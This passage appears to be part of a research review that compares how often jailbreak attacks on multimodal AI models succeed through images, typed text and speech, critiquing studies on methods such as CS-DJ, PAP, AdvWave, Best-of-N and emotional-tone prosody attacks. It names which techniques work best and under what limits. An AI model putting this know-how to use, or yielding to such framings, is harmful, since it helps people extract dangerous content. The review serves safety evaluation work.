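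The headline figures also come from the cases where the attacks worked best. The 89% is for requests to Meta's Llama 4 models about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. For general harmful requests, the highest success rate on those models was 40.8%. On GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V, the image attacks peaked at 17% to 24%, even on CBRN requests. The text samples were small too, with 60 general requests, 100 CBRN requests and 30 in a third category. If none of 60 requests succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 5%.

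*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of the image from that of the trick. It tested 313 harmful requests on GPT-4o in three ways. The bare requests succeeded 1.3% of the time, and adding an unrelated harmless image lowered that to 0.0%. Using a CS-DJ image, which splits the request into parts and surrounds them with distracting images, raised it to 28.4%. Adding an image alone therefore didn't weaken GPT-4o's safeguards. But the CS-DJ image also rewords the request, and the study didn't test the same rewording as typed text, so the wording could still account for much of the 28.4%.

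The study also shows that the score of a single image attack can change substantially with the image's formatting. On Gemma-3-4B, two renderings of CS-DJ that differed in their padding and borders scored 60% and 41%. That 19-point difference is larger than 14 of the 23 gaps between image and text that Azulay and colleagues found. The pictures' subject matter had less effect. Replacing scenes that matched the request with scenes made for other requests cut the success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B by 12 points and had no significant effect on the other four models.

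The choice of attack matters even more. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, CS-DJ succeeded 32% of the time, while FigStep and two versions of MML succeeded at most 2% of the time. Against GPT-4o, the MML attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time and FigStep never did. A researcher who tested image inputs with FigStep alone would conclude that both models were almost immune to image jailbreaks.

### Attacks that use both channels

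Many successful attacks put part of the trick in the picture and part in the text, so their overall scores can't show which input is weaker. *IDEATOR* tested the two parts separately on MiniGPT-4. The image parts alone succeeded on 85% of 100 requests and the text parts alone on 86%. Together they succeeded on 94%.

The parts failed on different topics. MiniGPT-4 was more likely to reject the text parts on crime, while the image parts were worse at drawing out hate speech and content about self-harm. This would explain why combining them helped. The pattern was similar when Azulay and colleagues tested their cipher on Claude Haiku 4.5, where images helped most with cybercrime and not at all with misinformation. But MiniGPT-4 is an old, weak model that complied with 35% of the requests without any attack, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems.

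Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *PolyJailbreak* that models put weaker safety limits on images than on text, which they call "multimodal safety asymmetry". Their attack succeeds more than 95% of the time on commercial models, including GPT-4o. It searches over combinations of text and image tricks and adapts them to the target, so that figure doesn't show how much the images contributed.

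Training a text model to accept images may also make text attacks on it easier. One of their experiments compared Vicuna-7B, a text-only model, with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which its developers made by training Vicuna further to accept images. Given the same 400 harmful requests as text only, LLaVA complied with 45.0% and Vicuna with 36.5%. Any further training can weaken refusals, so the image data may not be the cause. Either way, switching off image input afterwards would not reverse this effect.

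## Is audio still the weak point when text jailbreaks are read aloud?

Text-to-speech software can turn any text jailbreak into a recording, so matched pairs, with the same prompt in both forms, are easier to make for audio than for images. The pairs tested so far don't show that audio is weaker in general. In one comparison, spoken versions of strong text jailbreaks did worse than the typed versions, while in a larger one, the strongest spoken versions did slightly better. The evidence that tone of voice can weaken a model's refusals is clearer, but most of it comes from one open model.

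### The same jailbreaks, typed and spoken

In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to four open models and an audio version of GPT-4o, all of which accept both text and audio. They ran three text jailbreaks, converted the finished prompts to synthetic speech, and compared both versions with four attacks designed for audio.

They graded answers with StrongREJECT, which gives each answer a score from 0 to 1 for how specifically and convincingly it complies with the request. These are the averages over the five models:

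| Attack | Limit per request | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 try | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of strategies | 20 rounds | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| PAP, which rewrites the request persuasively | 25 rewrites | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| ReNeLLM, which nests the request in another task | 20 rounds | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| SSJ, which splits the request between text and speech | 1 recording | – | 0.62 |
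| Dialogue attack, a spoken conversation with typed instructions | 1 recording | – | 0.62 |
| VoiceJailbreak, a short spoken story | 3 recordings | – | 0.24 |
| Speech editing, which changes accent, speed and noise | 10 recordings | – | 0.23 |

The best typed attack scored 0.87, the best text jailbreak read aloud scored 0.70, and the best attacks designed for audio scored 0.62. The two attacks that reached 0.62 also need typed input, and an attacker who can type could use a text jailbreak instead.

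The paper concludes that text jailbreaks read aloud match or beat attacks designed for audio. On average, though, only PAP clearly beat the audio attacks, while AutoDAN-Turbo was level with the best two and ReNeLLM was well behind. PAP could also try 25 rewrites of a request, while SSJ and the dialogue attack each used one recording. With more tries, either might have closed the 0.08 gap with PAP.

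The gap between typed and spoken versions may also be overstated. The researchers apparently refined the wording of each jailbreak on typed input and then recorded the result, without a similar search for wording that worked in audio.

Refusals explain little of the drop. Under a simple check for refusal phrases, the three jailbreaks avoided refusal 97% to 99% of the time when typed and 94% when spoken, yet their harm scores fell by 0.12 to 0.26. The models mostly still answered the recordings, but less usefully. For ReNeLLM, Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to the text-to-speech system, which can omit or garble the symbols and line breaks that this attack relies on, so the lower score is closer to a comprehension failure than to better safety.

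Much of the difference between typed and spoken PAP comes from one model, InteractiveOmni, on which PAP scored 0.83 typed and 0.35 spoken. On the other four models, it averaged 0.82 typed and 0.78 spoken. Even on InteractiveOmni, 96% of responses to spoken PAP contained no refusal phrases.

### A larger comparison with the opposite result

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 246 harmful requests, sent as both text and speech. It used the same jailbreak prompts and number of tries for both, and counted an attack as successful when GPT-4o rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 for harm.

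| Attack | Tries per request | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 17.0% | 21.5% |
| ICA, which adds examples of harmful requests being answered | 3 | 15.6% | 42.3% |
| DeepInception, a story within a story | 1 | 36.8% | 21.8% |
| DAN, a role-play template | 1 | 33.2% | 22.8% |
| PAP | 40 | 86.3% | 90.4% |

PAP is the strongest attack in the table, and its spoken version beat the typed version on 11 of the 12 models, by up to 9 percentage points. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the typed version did better on average. Different methods may explain the disagreement. Peng and colleagues wrote 40 rewrites in advance and tried the same ones in both channels, which gives text no advantage. They also counted successes instead of averaging grades, so a spoken attack that draws a slightly less useful answer can still count as a full success.

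For plain requests, the averages hide large differences between models. LLaMA-Omni complied with 9.6% of typed requests and 58.9% of spoken ones, and VITA-1.0 with 12.6% and 41.5%. Without these two models, average compliance would be higher for typed requests (18.2%) than for spoken ones (15.8%). That difference comes from Spirit LM and SpeechGPT, which understand speech badly and got under 10% of answers right on a spoken quiz with four options per question. On the remaining eight models, compliance was 0.4 to 3.2 points higher for spoken requests.

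The two commercial models in the benchmark, GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash, complied more often with the spoken version in all ten comparisons. Some gaps were large. DAN's success rate on Gemini rose from 12.2% typed to 72.4% spoken, and DeepInception's on GPT-4o-Audio rose from 2.0% to 24.8%. When Hughes and colleagues used random changes instead of fixed prompts, audio attacks also succeeded more often than text attacks on Gemini 1.5, but less often on GPT-4o.

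These results may not apply to newer versions. Chen and colleagues tested a GPT-4o audio model released six months later. PAP scored 0.75 typed and 0.74 spoken, while the other two jailbreaks did better typed. The benchmark's typed condition was also slightly artificial for six models, including GPT-4o-Audio. These models require a recording, so the researchers gave them one second of silence along with the text.

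Peng and colleagues also tested four attacks that they classify as originating in audio:

| Attack | Tries per request | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| SSJ | 1 | 45.4% |
| AMSE, a set of sound edits | 18 | 54.2% |
| Best-of-N | 600 | 88.9% |
| AdvWave | Up to 30 rounds | 96.2% |

They conclude that attacks of this kind generally succeed more often than text jailbreaks read aloud. Their main evidence is AdvWave, but the version they used has little to do with sound. GPT-4o rewrites the request after each failure, and a text-to-speech system reads out the new wording, so it is essentially a text jailbreak that gets its feedback from an audio model. The benchmark has no typed version of AdvWave, so its 96.2% success rate can't show that audio is weaker than text.

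Excluding AdvWave, the best of these attacks is Best-of-N, which reached 88.9% with 600 tries. Spoken PAP reached 90.4% with 40 tries. PAP's persuasive wording was therefore the better choice for an attacker who can query the target model only a limited number of times.

### Why similar internal states should give similar results

Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect text jailbreaks to work in speech. Training leads a model to represent speech much like the matching text, and similar internal states should lead to similar answers, including harmful ones. They call this the alignment curse, where "alignment" means the match between text and audio, not the model's safety.

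Let z be the model's internal state after it has processed the input, and let f(z) be the probability of a harmful answer from that state. Typed jailbreaks produce states with a distribution P_text, and the spoken versions produce states with a distribution P_audio. The paper measures how far apart these are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical:

KL = average of log(P_audio(z) / P_text(z)), over states from spoken inputs

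If this is at most δ, a limit on the gap follows in three steps:

1. The chance of a harmful answer is the average of f(z), over P_text for typed inputs and over P_audio for spoken ones.
2. Since f(z) is always between 0 and 1, these two averages can't differ by more than the total variation distance. That is the largest difference between the probabilities that P_text and P_audio give to any one set of states.
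3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the total variation distance to √(δ/2).

So the probability of a harmful answer can differ between text and audio by at most √(δ/2). The table compares this limit with the measured gaps in StrongREJECT score.

| Model and attack | Estimated δ | Largest gap allowed | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
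| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, ReNeLLM | 3.33 | No limit | 0.26 |
| InteractiveOmni, PAP | 3.40 | No limit | 0.48 |
| InteractiveOmni, AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | No limit | 0.61 |
| InteractiveOmni, ReNeLLM | 3.37 | No limit | 0.47 |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the formula is uninformative once δ reaches 2. The paper treats 2 as the threshold below which jailbreaks should transfer, which is too generous. With a δ of 1.9, an attack that worked 90% of the time in text could work only 7% of the time in speech.

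The results fit the bound but test it only weakly. AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM lost almost the same amount on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, although their estimated δ differed by a factor of 15. The PAP result fits only narrowly. If its scores of 0.84 and 0.75 were exact probabilities, δ would have to be at least 0.027 under a sharper version of the same argument, slightly more than the estimate. With 100 requests, that difference could easily be due to chance.

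StrongREJECT scores aren't strictly probabilities either. The proof would work for any score between 0 and 1 that depended only on the answer. But StrongREJECT grades an answer against the request, so the same answer can score high for one request and low for another.

The estimates of δ are also rough. The researchers compressed each internal state to 15 numbers and trained a simple classifier to tell typed inputs from spoken ones. The worse the classifier did, the lower the estimated δ. Compression can hide differences but not create them, so the true δ may be higher than the estimate, which would make the allowed gap larger too. The proof also requires z to contain everything that affects the answer. The paper's plots use the final-layer state at the last token of the prompt. If the estimates of δ use it too, they leave out the states of earlier tokens, which the model still uses as it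 generates the answer.

Plots by Peng and colleagues give the general idea some support. In GLM-4-Voice, typed and spoken requests produced overlapping states, and plain requests succeeded at nearly equal rates (18.7% and 19.5%). In LLaMA-Omni, harmful and harmless requests produced separate states when typed but a single cluster when spoken, and plain requests succeeded far more often when spoken.

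A large δ doesn't show which channel is weaker, though. LLaMA-Omni was more vulnerable to speech and InteractiveOmni to text. A small δ means the two channels are about equally weak for those prompts and recordings, and this holds for refusals as much as for jailbreaks. It doesn't rule out an attack that changes the sound to push the internal states apart.

### When the attacker can only speak

Some voice assistants have no text box. To imitate an attack on such an assistant, Chen and colleagues built jailbreaks on Qwen3-Omni, read them aloud, and used them as transfer attacks on four other models. They compared these attacks with speech editing and VoiceJailbreak, which need no typed input.

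Among the text jailbreaks read aloud, PAP averaged 0.71, AutoDAN-Turbo 0.58 and ReNeLLM 0.48. Of the two audio attacks, VoiceJailbreak averaged 0.27 and speech editing 0.21. But the researchers transferred only text jailbreak prompts that had scored at least 0.75 on Qwen3-Omni, which probably removed many of the hardest requests. The audio attacks apparently faced all 100 requests, since their scores are the same as in the main experiment.

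The text jailbreaks still lead after a harsh correction for this. The paper reports more than 70 successful prompts to choose from. If each text jailbreak had covered 71 of the 100 requests and scored zero on the other 29, PAP would still average 0.50, AutoDAN-Turbo 0.41 and ReNeLLM 0.34. The two audio attacks also had more tries on the target, with ten recordings per request for speech editing and three for VoiceJailbreak, while the transferred prompts apparently had one try each.

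So removing a model's text input doesn't protect it from text jailbreaks, which can be read aloud instead. It is less certain whether they are the best option for an attacker who can only speak, because speech editing and VoiceJailbreak were the two weakest audio attacks in the main experiment.

### One story or twenty recordings

In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) tested stronger attacks that use only audio. They put 100 harmful requests to ten open models and timed each attack, including rewriting, making the recordings, running the target model and judging its answers.

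| Attack | Recordings per request | ASR | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | 1 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| Harmless tasks added around the request | 1 | 16.5% | 11.2 |
| Direct instructions to comply | 1 | 17.6% | 10.7 |
| Narrative framing, a role-play scenario | 1 | 37.6% | 11.9 |
| Signal Best-of-N, with sound effects | 20 | 22.3% | 58.5 |
| Acoustic Best-of-N, with different voices, styles and languages | 20 | 45.8% | 74.8 |

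The study has no typed versions of these attacks, so it can't rank audio against text. But it does help to separate what the attacker says from how it sounds.

Acoustic Best-of-N has the highest success rate, but it tried 20 recordings of each request, while narrative framing tried one story. Adding a second story would match that rate if it worked on just 13% of the requests the first one missed, and the two stories would take about 24 seconds, compared with 75 for the recordings. On three of the ten models, including Qwen3-Omni (45% versus 24%), one story already succeeded more often than 20 recordings.

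The times depend on the hardware and overstate the inconvenience to an attacker. Making the recordings took about 43 of the 75 seconds, but an attacker could do that in advance and run the 20 tries in parallel.

The ranking also changes when a model has defenses. The VoiceShield input filter cut the success rate of narrative framing from 37.6% to 16.2%, but that of acoustic Best-of-N only from 45.8% to 44.1%. With a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful spoken requests, both attacks succeeded about 10% of the time, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 17% to 46%.

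The name "acoustic" is misleading, because the attack also changes the words. It chooses among ten languages and translates the request, and only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English. A model may have had less safety training in some of those languages, as Derner and Batistič suggested for written requests. The 45.8% therefore combines the effects of language, voice, emotion and speed. Feng and colleagues list which features appeared in the successful recordings, but warn that this doesn't show which ones caused the successes.

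Changing the language of a single request doesn't usually make it more likely to succeed. In *JALMBench*, plain spoken requests succeeded 22.1% of the time in English and between 6.5% and 18.9% in nine other languages. But for Qwen2-Audio, the success rate rose from 7.3% in English to 27.2% in Portuguese. An attacker with 20 tries can benefit from that variation even if the average recording succeeds less often.

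Signal Best-of-N better shows what sound alone can do because it keeps the same English words. It uses ordinary effects such as noise, echo and pitch changes, whereas WhisperInject's alterations require white-box access. Its success rate after 20 tries was 22.3%, about three times the rate for one plain recording. The models always chose the most likely next token, so replaying an identical recording would have added little, and the changes must have helped. But any small disturbance might occasionally produce a different answer. Without testing 20 slightly altered versions of the typed request, we can't tell whether the gain is specific to audio.

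### The same words in another tone of voice

Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, studied delivery more directly by keeping the words fixed. Prosody is the pitch, rhythm, loudness and speed of speech. They had a text-to-speech system read each plain request in six styles, then removed recordings that speech recognition software transcribed wrongly, among other faults. That left 95 requests. These are the results for Qwen2-Audio, an open model:

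| Delivery | Tries per request | Harmful answers out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 1 | 4 |
| Neutral | 1 | 4 |
| Whispering | 1 | 28 |
| Commanding | 1 | 29 |
| Fast | 1 | 32 |
| Angry | 1 | 35 |
| Panicked | 1 | 38 |
| Any of the five styles in the same voice | 5 | 40 |
| Any of the six styles | 6 | 44 |

The total was 4 for both text and neutral speech, but changing the delivery raised it to as many as 38. All the styles except the commanding one used the same synthetic voice, so a change of speaker can't explain the result.

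Qian and Li warn that the total of 44 comes from six tries per request, while the controls had only one. The warning matters little on this model, because panic alone reached 38 and the other five tries added only six requests. If neutral speech has a 4-in-95 chance of working on each try, six independent tries would succeed on at most about 22 requests.

The extra tries matter much more on GPT-4o, where the six styles together succeeded on 15 of 95 requests, or 15.8%. Neutral speech succeeded on 2.1% with one try, and six independent tries at that rate could reach 12%, so repetition might account for most of the difference. The single-style results cover only Qwen2-Audio, so the effect of tone on GPT-4o is unclear.

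The same problem affects a test that separates emotional words from an emotional voice. On Qwen2-Audio, emotional wording in a flat voice succeeded on 11 requests, and neutral wording in an emotional voice succeeded on 44. But 44 is also the total across six vocal styles, so it appears to combine six tries per request. Comparing the 11 with the 38 from one panicked recording per request is fairer and still shows a large effect of voice.

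The study doesn't show which feature of the voice is responsible. Panicked speech, for example, was both faster and more varied in pitch than neutral speech. Human speakers produced a similar effect, so it is less likely to be a quirk of the synthetic voice. Three people each read 20 requests in a panicked voice, and 25 of the 60 recordings drew harmful answers.

Tone seems to matter less on other models. Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Now You Hear Me*, tested a version of the DeepInception story with 520 requests, using the same words in each condition:

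| Model | Typed | Neutral speech | Authoritative speech | Best of five styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 44.4% | 48.1% | 53.7% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.2% | 84.0% | 87.7% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 98.9% | 56.2% | 79.5% | 84.6% |

The headline gains compare typed text with the best of the five speech styles, which gave speech five chances to produce a high average. With the authoritative style chosen in advance, speech led text by 9 points on GPT-4o Realtime and by less than 2 on Gemini. Neutral speech made little difference on either model, but the paper reports it inconsistently, and another table lists it at 88.0% for Gemini and 80.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

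Text jailbreaks clearly outperformed spoken ones on Qwen2.5-Omni, but Yu and colleagues found that only 13.1% of the failed spoken attempts were refusals. In the rest, the model stopped too early, repeated itself endlessly, or did both. Better safeguards against speech therefore weren't the main reason for the gap, and a more reliable version of the model might comply more often with spoken jailbreaks without any change in its safety training.

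Qian and Li tested plain requests, and an urgent tone barely raised the success rate on the commercial models, from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Those gains amount to a few requests out of 300, far less than the jump that panic produced on Qwen2-Audio.

Changing the speaker also generally has little effect. Across the 12 models in *JALMBench*, the average rate for plain spoken requests stayed between 21.5% and 24.5% whether the voice was male, female, British, Indian, Australian, human or synthetic. Qwen2-Audio was again unusually sensitive, and its rate rose from 7.3% with the default neutral voice to 15.4% with either a male or a female voice. This suggests that the large effect of panic may also be partly specific to that model.
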